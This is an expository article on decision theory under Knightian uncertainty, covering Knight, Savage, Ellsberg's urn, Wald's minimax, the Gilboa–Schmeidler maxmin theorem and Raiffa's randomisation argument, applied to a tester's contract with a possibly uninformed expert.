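# Decision-making under Knightian uncertainty about data-generating processes

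## Risk, uncertainty and unknown data-generating processes

Knightian uncertainty, also called ambiguity, is uncertainty too vague to represent with a single probability distribution. It is named after the American economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished it from risk, where people know the probabilities. Decision theorists study how an agent should choose under such uncertainty and how people actually choose. The problem is especially difficult when the result of a choice depends on future data and the agent does not know the data-generating process, the probability law that produces the observations.

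Even well-studied risks can lack an agreed probability. In *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, Gilboa and Marinacci (2011) entered the details of an imaginary 70-year-old smoker into five online heart-disease calculators and got ten-year risks between 25% and 53%. For his partner, with the same readings, the range was 11% to 27%. Those calculators draw on data from many separate patients. Revolutions and financial crises offer far fewer past cases, and one crisis may well influence the next.

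*Falsifiability* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) models an extreme version of the problem that has an exact answer. A tester offers a self-described expert a contract with a small reward for a theory about future data and a large fine if the data refute it. The expert knows nothing about the process that generates the data and expects the worst. Whether the expert should sign depends on a few concepts, most of them older than the model.

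### What Knight meant

Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) calls measurable uncertainty "risk" and reserves "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind. A fire insurer can estimate fairly well how many houses will burn, even without knowing which ones, and so can treat the losses as a regular cost. Knight wrote that measurable uncertainty is therefore "not in effect an uncertainty at all". He used the distinction to explain why real firms regularly make profits and losses, when perfect competition should push prices down to cost and leave no profit. Because firms can plan for known chances, he concluded that unmeasurable uncertainty must account for these profits and losses.

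Economists have mostly read Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty as a claim that the agent has probabilities under risk but not under uncertainty. LeRoy and Singell (1987), in *Knight on Risk and Uncertainty*, called that a misreading. They argued that Knight accepted that people always act as if they had subjective probabilities, or personal degrees of belief. In their view, he used "uncertainty" to mean situations in which insurance markets collapse, either because insured people take less care (moral hazard) or because the people most likely to claim are the keenest to buy (adverse selection). They could point to a passage in which Knight has a businessman estimate both the outcome of a venture and the probability that his estimate is right.

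Langlois and Cosgel (1993), in *Frank Knight on Risk, Uncertainty, and the Firm*, rejected the textbook reading and thought the insurance-market reading a considerable improvement, but incomplete. They took the same passage to describe two judgements: the businessman first works out what could happen, and then how likely each possibility is. Knight's uncertainty, they argued, lies in the first step, where in his words "there is no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". Insurance markets can run into trouble even when everyone agrees on how to classify the possibilities. Similarly, in the standard model of the used-car market, sellers know more than buyers about which cars are bad, but everyone agrees on what makes a car good or bad.

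Knight's talk of measurable and unmeasurable quantities helps explain why the textbook reading took hold, but the passage about the businessman is real evidence against it. Little in the later theory depends on which reading is right. Olszewski and Sandroni mention the dispute in a footnote and use the modern definition, under which a person faces uncertainty when the available information is too imprecise to summarise with a probability. Gilboa and Marinacci note that decision theorists now use "ambiguity", "uncertainty" and "Knightian uncertainty" interchangeably for unknown probabilities.

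### Savage's benchmark

The theory that Knightian uncertainty challenges is subjective expected utility, which the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. It starts from states and acts. A state is a full description of how everything relevant to the decision turns out, so that exactly one state is the true one. An act is an option described by what it yields in each state. "Bet $100 on red" is an act: it yields the prize in the states where a red ball comes out and nothing in the others. If *p*(*s*) is the probability of state *s*, and *u* a function that measures how much the agent values each result, the expected utility of an act *f* is

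EU(*f*) = Σ *p*(*s*) · *u*(*f*(*s*)), summed over all states *s*.

Savage started from the agent's preferences between acts, without assuming that the agent has probabilities in mind, and laid down axioms for those preferences. He proved that if the preferences satisfy the axioms, there is exactly one probability distribution *p* and one utility function *u* (apart from the choice of its zero and unit) such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, explains that this result is so powerful as advice because anyone who accepts the axioms ought to act as if they held a single definite belief, whatever their philosophy of probability. Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty is then unnecessary, since every uncertainty becomes a risk with personal probabilities.

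The sure-thing principle is the most important axiom for what follows. According to this principle, if two acts pay the same amount when some event happens, the agent's preference between them should depend only on what they pay when it does not happen. Changing the shared payment equally for both acts should therefore never reverse the preference.

The theorem gives the agent a reason to have some probability distribution but doesn't help in finding the right one. Gilboa and Marinacci report an argument, which Gilboa developed with Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler, that someone with no grounds for a particular distribution can only pick one arbitrarily, and that it is hard to see why basing weighty decisions on an arbitrary choice should count as rational. If there were good reasons for the choice, other people ought to share it. Defenders of Savage can reply that anyone who refuses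 to pick must break one of the axioms, each of which looks compelling. So it matters a good deal whether there are cases in which sensible people, after reflection, would rather give up an axiom.

### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, offered such a case. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. A person has to choose between bets A and B, then between bets C and D, on the draw of one ball.

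| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: red | $100 | $0 | $0 | exactly 1/3 |
| B: black | $0 | $100 | $0 | between 0 and 2/3 |
| C: red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| D: black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | exactly 2/3 |

People commonly prefer A to B and D to C, in both cases taking the bet with the known chance. But A and B both pay nothing on yellow, and C and D both pay $100. If yellow is ignored, C is identical to A, and D to B. The sure-thing principle therefore requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer C to D as well.

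The same contradiction appears in the probabilities. Let *r*, *b* and *y* be the person's probabilities of red, black and yellow. Preferring A to B means *r* > *b*. Preferring D to C means *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, so *b* > *r*. No probability distribution satisfies both inequalities, however the person values money, as long as they prefer $100 to nothing.

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) wrote that in some situations many reasonable people "neither wish nor tend to conform to the Savage postulates". He regarded their behaviour as deliberate and orderly, not as a slip they would correct once they noticed it. Savage himself violated his own axioms when Ellsberg presented him with such choices.

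*A Test of Mechanical Ambiguity* (Oechssler and Roomets, 2014) collects results from 40 experiments with Ellsberg urns. On average, 56.6% of subjects were ambiguity averse, meaning that they preferred known chances to unknown ones, but the figure ranged from 8% to 93%. Some of those subjects may have been indifferent and chosen the colour with known chances as a tie-breaker. In the experiments that checked for a strict preference, the average was 51.2%. Subjects may also avoid the ambiguous colour because they suspect the experimenter of stacking the urn. To rule that out, Oechssler and Roomets had their own subjects hammer nails into a board at random, then let rubber balls bounce down through the nails to determine the mix of colours, so that not even the experimenters could know the odds. About 40% of these subjects avoided the ambiguous colour and roughly 25% sought it out.

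Newer work points to mild average aversion to unknown probabilities, with wide differences between people. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analysed 154 subjects who each divided money many times among three states. One state had a known probability of 1/3, and the other two had unknown probabilities adding up to 2/3. The subjects' choices fitted expected utility about as well as the choices of people who knew all three probabilities. A model that puts extra weight on the worst case was the better fit for 42.9% of subjects, and a model with a single fixed distribution was the better fit for 44.8%. The extra weight was small for most people, so the typical subject was far from considering only the worst case.

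It is also unclear how much of the pattern comes from people's beliefs and how much from their attitudes to betting. In *What I Disbelieve*, Go and Anderson (2026) asked 209 students how strongly they disbelieved that each colour or pair of colours would come up, with no bet involved. Only 6.4% gave answers in Ellsberg's pattern, while about 41% expressed equal disbelief throughout. This suggests that many people who avoid the black ball do so because they dislike staking money on unknown odds, not because they think black is less likely than red. Several decision rules allow for such a dislike, including maxmin expected utility, which ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over a set of distributions.

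Savage's theory is also easier to apply to the urn than to most real decisions, because the instructions treat black and yellow alike, which makes equal probabilities a natural guess. Formenti, following Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, distinguishes symmetry based on evidence from symmetry based on ignorance. A person who gives war and peace even odds because they know nothing about either has only symmetry based on ignorance.

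### From one draw to a stream of data

Forecasts usually concern a series of observations, such as daily rainfall, monthly inflation or repeated draws from an urn. In Olszewski and Sandroni's framework, one outcome from a finite list occurs in each period, and a path is a complete, possibly infinite, sequence of outcomes. A path determines the answer to every question that the data could answer, so it corresponds to a state in Savage's framework, and an act is an option with a payoff for each path.

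A theory is a rule that turns any finite record of data into probabilities for the next observation. For example, when red and black balls are drawn from an urn with replacement, one simple theory gives the next ball a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*t* + 2) of being red after *t* draws, *k* of which were red. This probability is 1/2 before any draws, 2/3 after one red ball and 3/4 after two. Multiplying such one-step forecasts gives the probability of any finite record, so the probability of red, red, black is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12.

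A theory in this sense consists only of forecasts, without a mechanism or explanation. Together, the forecasts determine the probability of every finite record, as does the data-generating process. An expert who knows the process can therefore report it as a theory, and a listener who believes the expert then faces risk rather than uncertainty. However, an invented theory has exactly the same form, and the listener never observes the process itself. The listener sees only the beginning of one path, which many different processes could have produced.

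### Three layers of uncertainty

Formenti, using a classification by Lars Peter Hansen and Massimo Marinacci, separates three layers of uncertainty about the data-generating process.

Risk is the uncertainty that remains within one fully specified model. If the agent knows that Ellsberg's urn holds 30 balls of each colour, it still can't predict the colour of the next ball, but it knows that each of the three colours has probability 1/3.

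Ambiguity is uncertainty about which model in a set is the right one, when the agent is confident that the set contains it. The urn as Ellsberg described it can hold from 0 to 60 black balls, which makes 61 models. All of them assign red a probability of 1/3, but each assigns different probabilities to black and yellow.

Misspecification is the possibility that every model in the set is wrong. For example, whoever filled the urn may have put the red balls in last, and the hand may draw from the top. Red would then come up more than one time in three, which none of the 61 models allows for. Formenti distinguishes misspecification from ambiguity by what the agent expects from further evidence. An agent who faces only ambiguity expects her beliefs to settle on one model in the set, given enough data. An agent who fears misspecification does not count on that, and decision theorists have developed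 separate criteria for this case.

Whether misspecification can arise depends on how large the set of models is. It is a real concern for a statistician with three favourite models. Someone who admits every conceivable process, like the uninformed expert in Olszewski and Sandroni's model, avoids misspecification but faces the most severe ambiguity possible. All three layers take the list of possible outcomes as given. The businessman whom Langlois and Cosgel found in Knight cannot yet say what might happen, so his problem comes before any of them.

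### A contract about one draw

Olszewski and Sandroni introduce their problem with a single draw from an urn that holds balls of *n* colours. A tester would pay to know the urn's composition, and an expert offers to tell her. The expert is either informed, having looked inside the urn, or uninformed, and the tester cannot tell which. She also has no probabilities of her own about the urn.

If the expert says that every colour is possible, no draw can prove the statement false. The tester therefore takes a lead from Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that a scientific statement must be one that observation could refute, and insists on a claim that rules something out. The rules are these:

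1. Before the draw the expert accepts or refuses the contract. Refusing yields 0.
2. An expert who accepts must name a colour that, according to the expert, will not come up. The expert cannot change the answer later.
3. Someone draws one ball. The expert receives the reward *u* for having made a claim, and loses the penalty *d* if the ball has the named colour.

Accepting yields *u* if the claim survives and *u* − *d* if it fails. The penalty *d* is larger than the reward *u*, so a failed claim leaves the expert worse off than refusing. Both amounts are in units of utility, not money. In the original version, the expert submits a probability distribution that assigns zero to at least one colour. When there is only one zero, its position alone determines the expert's payoff, so naming the colour is equivalent. In the full model, data arrive indefinitely and the expert submits a theory instead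 of a colour.

Take the smallest case, with two colours, red and black, a reward of 2 and a penalty of 3:

| Expert's choice | Red ball comes out | Black ball comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Name red | −1 | 2 |
| Name black | 2 | −1 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

The columns are states and the rows are acts, as in Savage's theory. An informed expert also has a probability for each state, while an uninformed expert has none. The contract doesn't restrict how the expert chooses the colour, whether from knowledge, on a hunch or by tossing a coin, and the tester sees only the answer.

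## The worst-case rule and its axioms

An expert who has no probabilities for red and black can't compare the contract's rows by expected utility, but a cautious expert can still compare them by the worst result each row allows. The statistician Abraham Wald turned this idea into a general statistical method, and the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler later worked out which preferences lead to it.

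### Wald's criterion

In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) considered a statistician who observes a sequence of data and knows only that its distribution *F* belongs to some class Ω. She has to choose a plan *δ* that specifies which observations to make, when to stop, and what to decide based on the results. The plan's expected loss *L*(*F*, *δ*) depends on the true distribution and includes the cost of collecting the data.

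One of Wald's examples is a buyer who must accept or reject a batch of goods without knowing what proportion of them is defective. Testing every item would cost too much, so the buyer tests a sample. A lenient plan, such as accepting the batch unless half the sample fails, works well for good batches and badly for poor ones. A very strict plan has the opposite fault. If the buyer had probabilities for the possible proportions, she could pick the plan with the lowest average loss. Wald thought that in many problems such probabilities don't exist, or exist but are unknown to the statistician. For those problems he proposed the minimax criterion, which is to choose the plan *δ* that minimises

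max *L*(*F*, *δ*), where the maximum runs over all *F* in Ω.

Since a loss is a negative gain, minimising the largest expected loss is the same as maximising the smallest expected gain.

Wald described the problem as a game in which Nature picks the distribution and the statistician picks the plan, neither seeing the other's choice. He conceded that Nature can hardly want the statistician to lose. But because the statistician doesn't know what Nature chose, he thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if Nature did want that. This is a modest defence, since not knowing an opponent's move is no reason to think the opponent hostile.

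Wald also found that, under fairly general conditions, a minimax plan has the lowest average loss for a particular assignment of probabilities to the members of Ω. He called these probabilities least favourable because they make the lowest achievable average loss as high as possible. In any single problem, then, a statistician who uses the minimax criterion can act just like someone who has probabilities. However, the least favourable probabilities depend on the available plans and their losses, so they change from one problem to the next, whereas Savage's agent uses the same probabilities for every choice.

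Wald treated Ω as part of the problem statement and expected that in most problems it would exclude many conceivable distributions. He did not derive the criterion from axioms about preferences.

### The theorem of Gilboa and Schmeidler

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, supplied such a derivation, and the journal version followed in 1989. They started, as Savage had, from an agent's preferences between acts. They then found the axioms under which the agent ranks each act *f* by

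*V*(*f*) = min Σ *P*(*s*) · *u*(*f*(*s*)),

where the sum runs over all states *s* and the minimum over all probability distributions *P* in a set *C*, the set of priors. (With infinitely many states, an integral replaces the sum.) The agent works out the expected utility of *f* under every distribution in *C*, keeps the lowest figure, and chooses the act for which this figure is highest. If *C* contains just one distribution, the formula is the same as Savage's.

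The theorem uses a framework from Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann, in which the result of an act in each state is a lottery with known odds, such as a 50% chance of $100. Acts can therefore be mixed. In each state, the mixture α*f* + (1 − α)*g* gives *f*'s lottery with probability α and *g*'s lottery with probability 1 − α. A constant act gives the same lottery in every state, so it involves risk but no ambiguity. In the axioms below, *f* ≿ *g* means that the agent likes *f* at least as much as *g*, *f* ≻ *g* means that the agent strictly prefers *f*, and *f* ~ *g* means that the agent is indifferent.

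| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Weak order | *f* ≿ *g* or *g* ≿ *f*; if *f* ≿ *g* and *g* ≿ *h*, then *f* ≿ *h* | The agent can compare any two acts, and the comparisons never run in a circle. |
| Certainty independence | For every constant act *h* and 0 < α < 1: *f* ≻ *g* if and only if α*f* + (1 − α)*h* ≻ α*g* + (1 − α)*h* | Mixing two acts with the same constant act doesn't change which of them the agent prefers. |
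| Continuity | If *f* ≻ *g* ≻ *h*, then α*f* + (1 − α)*h* ≻ *g* ≻ β*f* + (1 − β)*h* for some α and β between 0 and 1 | No act is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it settles the matter. |
| Monotonicity | If *f*(*s*) ≿ *g*(*s*) in every state *s*, then *f* ≿ *g* | An act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. |
| Uncertainty aversion | If *f* ~ *g* and 0 < α < 1, then α*f* + (1 − α)*g* ≿ *f* | Mixing two equally good acts never makes the agent worse off. |
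| Non-degeneracy | *f* ≻ *g* for some *f* and *g* | The agent is not indifferent between all acts. |

The standard theory of expected utility in this framework also assumes weak order, continuity, monotonicity and non-degeneracy. It adds full independence, which extends certainty independence to every act *h* and has the same role as Savage's sure-thing principle. Gilboa and Schmeidler kept independence only for constant acts and added uncertainty aversion.

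They made the change because full independence rules out a preference for hedging. In an example adapted from Gilboa and Marinacci, there are two possible states; *f* pays $100 only in state 1, and *g* pays $100 only in state 2. An agent who has no idea which state is true may well be indifferent between them. Under full independence, mixing each act half and half with *g* must preserve the indifference, so the mixture of *f* and *g* must be exactly as good as *g* mixed with itself, which is just *g*. But the mixture of *f* and *g* gives a 50% chance of $100 in either state, so the agent knows its odds, while the odds of *g* are unknown. Someone who dislikes unknown odds has good reason to prefer the mixture, and uncertainty aversion allows that preference.

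Mixing an act with a constant act can't produce this kind of hedge, because the constant act adds the same lottery in every state and so doesn't offset a loss in one state with a gain in another. Gilboa and Marinacci compare such mixing to changing the unit of measurement. Gilboa and Schmeidler also thought people can picture a mixture with a constant act more easily than a mixture with an arbitrary one, and are therefore less likely to reverse their preference.

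According to the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy the first five axioms if and only if there are a utility function *u* and a non-empty, closed and convex set *C* such that the agent ranks acts by *V*. A convex set contains every average of its members. Including these averages does not change the worst case, since an average of several expected utilities is never below the lowest of them. The utility function is unique apart from its zero and unit. If non-degeneracy also holds, *C* is unique, and it contains a single distribution exactly when the agent satisfies full independence. Gilboa and Marinacci report a sharper version, in which *C* contains a single distribution exactly when an equal mixture of two equally good acts is never better than either.

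*Maxmin Expected Utility over Savage Acts with a Set of Priors* (Casadesus-Masanell, Klibanoff and Ozdenoren, 2000) derives the same rule for Savage acts, without using lotteries with known odds. This answers a possible objection that such lotteries have no place in a theory of unknown odds.

### Why the axioms lead to a minimum

None of the axioms refers to a worst case, but together they imply the minimum in the rule. With two states, the derivation takes only a few lines. An act is then a pair of utilities (*x*, *y*), one for each state. Suppose the agent is indifferent between (1, 0), (0, 1) and a sure utility of 1/4.

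Under certainty independence, multiplying both utilities by a positive number multiplies the value of the act by that number, and adding the same sure amount in both states raises the value by that amount. If *x* is larger than *y*, the act (*x*, *y*) consists of a sure *y* plus *x* − *y* units of (1, 0). Its value is therefore *y* + (*x* − *y*)/4, or *x*/4 + 3*y*/4, which is its expected utility when the better state has probability 1/4. If *y* is larger, the same steps give 3*x*/4 + *y*/4, and again the better state has probability 1/4. In both cases the value is the lowest expected utility over all distributions that give state 1 a probability between 1/4 and 3/4.

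Uncertainty aversion makes this a minimum rather than a maximum. If the agent had valued (1, 0) and (0, 1) at 3/4 each, the same calculation would always have put a probability of 3/4 on the better state. An equal mixture of the two acts yields a sure 1/2, which is less than 3/4, so mixing would have made the agent worse off.

The general proof by Gilboa and Schmeidler follows a similar path:

1. For constant acts, certainty independence amounts to the independence axiom of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose theorem on choice between lotteries provides the utility function *u*.
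2. For every act there is a constant act that the agent likes equally well. The utility of that constant act serves as the value of the original act. This turns each act into a list *a* of utilities, one per state, with a value *I*(*a*).
3. By monotonicity, raising the utilities never lowers *I*. By certainty independence, *I*(*ka*) = *k* · *I*(*a*) for every positive number *k*, and *I*(*a* + *c*) = *I*(*a*) + *c* for every constant *c*. By uncertainty aversion, *I*(*a* + *b*) ≥ *I*(*a*) + *I*(*b*).
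4. It follows that the lists with a value above 1 form a convex region. Now take a list *b* with a positive value and rescale it so that its value is 1. A separation theorem from geometry provides a flat boundary that passes through the rescaled list and keeps the whole region on one side.
5. The properties in step 3 ensure that the coefficients of this boundary are never negative and add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution. The expected utility of *b* under this distribution equals *I*(*b*), and the expected utility of any other list *a* is at least *I*(*a*).
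6. Collecting the distributions for all such lists, along with their averages and limits, gives the set *C*. The value of every act is its lowest expected utility over *C*.

The set is unique because any two different closed and convex sets produce different rankings of acts. If a distribution belongs to only one of the sets, then by the separation theorem some act has a different lowest expected utility under each set. A constant act with a value in between ranks above that act under one set and below it under the other.

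Schmeidler had earlier proposed Choquet expected utility, a theory in which the agent assigns each event a single number, and these numbers need not add up like probabilities. For ambiguity-averse agents, the numbers are lower limits on probabilities, and the theory is a special case of the worst-case rule. Sets of priors can express information that such limits cannot. Gilboa and Marinacci give the example of someone who knows only that state 2 is at least twice as likely as state 3. The tightest limits on the probabilities of individual events only restrict state 3 to at most 1/3. They still permit probabilities of 2/3, 0 and 1/3 for states 1, 2 and 3, even though state 3 is then more likely than state 2. A set of priors can exclude that distribution. Formenti describes the worst-case rule as easier to work with than Schmeidler's theory and arguably more intuitive.

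### Ellsberg's urn

The urn with 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones illustrates the rule. The $100 prize has a utility of 1, winning nothing has a utility of 0, and *b* is the probability of black. Given the urn's description, *b* can be anything from 0 to 2/3, and the probability of yellow is 2/3 − *b*.

| Bet | Expected utility | Least favourable *b* | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|
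| A: red | 1/3 | any | 1/3 |
| B: black | *b* | 0 | 0 |
| C: red or yellow | 1 − *b* | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| D: black or yellow | 2/3 | any | 2/3 |

The agent prefers A to B and D to C, the pattern that no single probability distribution can produce. Bet B is at its worst if the urn contains no black balls, and bet C is at its worst if it contains no yellow ones. The urn cannot lack both colors, so the agent is not acting on a single pessimistic belief about its contents.

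Ellsberg's pattern violates full independence as well as the sure-thing principle. Mixing bet A half and half with a bet on yellow gives bet C at half strength, and mixing bet B the same way gives bet D at half strength. Certainty independence allows the pattern because it covers only mixtures with constant acts, and a bet on yellow is not constant. The black and yellow balls total exactly 60, so a prize on yellow perfectly hedges a bet on black. Adding the same prize to a bet on red only introduces ambiguity.

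An agent can show this pattern without considering every possible urn. The agent prefers A to B if the lowest *b* in the set is below 1/3, and D to C if the highest is above 1/3. Someone who considers only urns with 29, 30 or 31 black balls therefore makes the same choices. Bet B is then worth 29/90 against 30/90 for bet A, and bet C is worth 59/90 against 60/90 for bet D. We can tell from someone's answers to Ellsberg's two questions that they dislike ambiguity, but not how many urns they have in mind.

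### Total ignorance

An agent who can't rule out any probability distribution over the states has a set of priors that contains all of them. The agent then needs to look only at the worst state. An expected utility is a weighted average of the utilities across states, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them. The set also includes the distribution that gives the worst state a probability of one, and under that distribution the expected utility equals that minimum.

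For choices about future data, the states are paths. A process that is certain to produce one particular path is itself a possible data-generating process, so an agent who considers every process must consider it too. For any act with a worst path,

min over all processes of the expected utility = min over all paths of the utility.

The same reasoning applies to an agent who is also unsure how likely each process is. Averaging over processes gives another distribution over paths, which the set already contains.

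Olszewski and Sandroni use this rule for their uninformed expert, and describe it as the most pessimistic of the rules that Gilboa and Schmeidler axiomatised. In the one-draw contract with a reward of 2 and a penalty of 3, naming either red or black is worth −1, because the urn may contain only balls of the named colour. Refusing is worth 0, so the expert refuses. Even with a hundred colours, naming one is still worth *u* − *d*, because the urn may contain only that colour.

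A little knowledge can change the decision. If *q* is the highest probability that the expert's set allows for the named colour, naming it is worth 2 − 3*q*, which is positive when *q* is below 2/3. An expert who knows only that at most 60% of the balls are red can name red, for a worst-case value of 0.2. An expert who has seen inside the urn does better, since one of the two colours has a probability of at most 1/2 and naming it is worth at least 0.5. The contract thus seems to attract informed experts and turn away ignorant ones, but this assumes that the ignorant expert does not choose a colour at random, such as by tossing a coin.

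Total ignorance also produces many ties. If the person facing Ellsberg's urn knew nothing about its contents, not even the number of red balls, all four bets would have a worst-case value of 0. The person would be indifferent between a bet on red and a bet on red or yellow, although the second bet wins whenever the first does and sometimes when it doesn't. The monotonicity axiom forbids preferring the bet on red but allows indifference. Wald dealt with such cases separately, calling a plan admissible if no other plan is at least as good under every distribution and better under some. The bet on red is not admissible, so a careful user of the worst-case rule would discard it.

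### Two readings of the set of priors

In the urn example, the instructions determined the set, which contained everything consistent with 30 red balls and nothing else. Wald understood Ω the same way. In the theorem, an observer infers the set from the agent's choices, and the axioms include nothing about what the agent knows. The agent values a bet that yields utility 1 if an event happens, and 0 otherwise, at the lowest probability of that event in the set. Subtracting the value of the opposite bet from 1 gives the highest probability.

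*Attitude toward imprecise information* (Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues, 2008) presents a theory that contains both sets. The agent compares pairs, each made up of an act and a set of distributions known to contain the true one. The agent can therefore compare a bet on black from an urn with 50 black and 50 white balls with the same bet from an urn of unknown composition. Two assumptions link information to choice. If the set contains a single distribution, the agent treats the act as an ordinary lottery. If one act is at least as good as another under every distribution in the set, it is at least as good given the whole set. Together with axioms like those of Gilboa and Schmeidler, these assumptions imply that the agent applies the worst-case rule to an inner set, which lies inside the given one. Under a further axiom about mixtures, one agent is more averse to imprecise information than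 another exactly when the first agent's inner set always contains the second agent's.

Under additional axioms, the agent obtains the inner set by shrinking the given set towards its centre. The value of an act is then

ε × (lowest expected utility over the given set) + (1 − ε) × (expected utility at the centre),

where ε, a number between 0 and 1, measures the aversion to imprecision. For Ellsberg's urn the centre is *b* = 1/3. Bet B is worth (1 − ε)/3 and bet C is worth (2 − ε)/3. With ε = 1 these are the worst-case values from the table, 0 and 1/3. With ε = 0 the agent simply maximises expected utility and is indifferent between A and B and between C and D. Any ε above 0, however small, produces Ellsberg's pattern.

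A set that an observer infers from choices is therefore poor evidence of what the agent believes. Gilboa and Marinacci give the example of a person who bets on a coin as if heads had a probability of exactly 1/2. The person may know that the coin is fair, or may know nothing about it and not mind the uncertainty. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, argued more generally that a theorem of this type compactly redescribes a class of behaviour, and that formal inference alone cannot establish what explains the behaviour. On this view, the theorem gives the conditions under which people choose as if they were minimising over a set, but does not explain why they do so.

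Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality*, offer one explanation. Their agent has two rankings based on the same set of priors. In the "objective" ranking, one act is at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every prior. This leaves many pairs of acts unranked, such as bets A and B when A is better in urns with few black balls and worse in urns with many. When the agent has to choose anyway, the "subjective" ranking compares acts by their lowest expected utility across the set, and here it favours A. In this account, the priors in the set represent the views the agent can defend to others, and the agent uses the worst-case rule to choose when those views conflict.

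### Pessimism and the choice of a set

Gilboa and Marinacci report that many people find the worst-case rule extreme, "almost paranoid", because it seems to assume that Nature will pick the probabilities out of spite. They reply that the axioms do not look paranoid, and that the set reflects taste as well as information, so it need not contain every possibility. The person who considered only three of the 61 urns was following the same rule without being especially pessimistic.

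This is a good defence of the rule as a description of choices, but it is less useful to someone who reads the set as Wald did. If the set must contain every distribution that fits the evidence, the rule is extreme, as Gilboa and Marinacci accept. They also discuss rival criteria that take more than the worst prior into account. In the one-draw contract, the choice of criterion can determine whether the expert signs. Suppose the expert knows nothing about the urn but follows the shrinking formula of Gajdos and colleagues, with equal chances of red and black as the centre. Naming red is worth −1 in the worst case and 0.5 at the centre, so its value is 0.5 − 1.5ε. If ε is below 1/3, this value is positive, and the expert names a colour and signs.

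Multiplying all utilities by ten multiplies both the worst-case value and the average over the set by ten, so the gap between them grows in proportion to the stakes. For small bets, it matters little whether an agent follows the worst-case rule or averages. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) examines agents who satisfy independence only approximately, and finds that large departures from expected utility come from acts with large stakes.

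The same scaling property has also drawn criticism. Certainty independence implies that an agent uses the same set for every act, however good or bad the act is overall. Someone could reasonably take more possibilities seriously when their livelihood is in danger than when they are financially secure. *Utility-Level-Dependent Ambiguity* (2026) develops a model in which the set may change with the overall value of the act.

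Critics can also call the set of distributions arbitrary, since Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem is no more help in finding the right set than Savage's is in finding the right distribution. Someone who can't decide whether an event has a probability of 0.3 or 0.4 can include both, which is an improvement, but they still have to justify leaving out 0.29. Sometimes the evidence determines which probabilities to include, as the description of Ellsberg's urn does. Someone who is totally ignorant of the probabilities doesn't have this problem, because their set includes every distribution.

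Removing distributions from a set cannot lower the lowest expected utility. So if an expert who considers every possible process expects to gain from the tester's contract, every expert with the same utilities and a smaller set does too, including one with a single distribution. Olszewski and Sandroni chose their assumptions for this reason. They regard the extreme pessimist as unrealistic, but as the hardest case for their claim that ignorant experts will sign. If the extreme pessimist refuses a contract, other experts may still accept it. Naming a colour is worth −1 to the extreme pessimist, but the expert who knows that at most 60% of the balls are red can name red and gain.

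## Randomising one's choice as protection against ambiguity

The worst-case expert refuses the one-draw contract because naming either red or black is worth −1. But the expert could also toss a coin to choose the colour. Decision theorists have disagreed since 1961 about whether that helps.

### Raiffa's coin

In reply to Ellsberg, the decision theorist Howard Raiffa proposed choosing the bet by tossing a coin. *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion* (Saito, 2011) restates his argument for an urn with red and black balls in unknown proportions, where a correct bet on the colour pays 1 and a wrong one pays nothing. People who prefer known even odds can create them by betting on red if a fair coin lands heads and on black if it lands tails. Whichever colour is drawn, they had an even chance of betting on it, so by Raiffa's argument they have no reason to avoid the urn.

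The same trick works on the tester's contract with a reward of 2 and a penalty of 3:

| Coin | Red ball comes out | Black ball comes out | Lowest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads: name red | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Tails: name black | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Average over the toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The expected payoff is 0.5 whichever ball comes out, so an expert who knows nothing about the urn can expect to gain by signing.

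The coin doesn't have to be exactly fair. If the expert names red with probability *p*, the expected payoff is 2 − 3*p* when a red ball comes out and 3*p* − 1 when a black one does. The lower of these is highest at *p* = 1/2, but it stays above zero for any *p* between 1/3 and 2/3.

More colours make the contract even more attractive. An expert who picks one of *n* colours with equal probabilities has a 1/*n* chance of naming the colour that comes out, so the plan is worth *u* − *d*/*n*. With a hundred colours, that is 1.97. To deter this expert, the tester would need a penalty above 4 with two colours and above 200 with a hundred. When the data never end, the expert can randomise over whole theories instead of colours.

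### After the coin has landed

Saito objects that the coin only postpones the problem. If it lands heads, the expert has to name red, still knows nothing about the urn, and faces a worst case of −1. Tails leads to the same position with black. It seems odd to value a plan at 0.5 when it is certain to end in a position worth −1.

The two sides are calculating different things. Let *E*(*f*, *P*) be the expected utility of act *f* if the distribution *P* is the true one, and let a fair coin choose between acts *f* and *g*. Raiffa averages over the coin and then looks for the worst distribution in the set of priors *C*:

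value before the toss = min [½ *E*(*f*, *P*) + ½ *E*(*g*, *P*)], with the minimum over all *P* in *C*.

His critics look for the worst distribution after each side of the coin and then average:

value after the toss = ½ min *E*(*f*, *P*) + ½ min *E*(*g*, *P*), with each minimum over all *P* in *C*.

For the contract, the value before the toss is 0.5 and the value after the toss is ½ × (−1) + ½ × (−1) = −1. The value before the toss can never be lower than the value after it, because it must be calculated with the same distribution for both acts. The value after the toss can be calculated with a different distribution for each act, here an urn full of red balls for heads and an urn full of black balls for tails, even though no single urn can be both.

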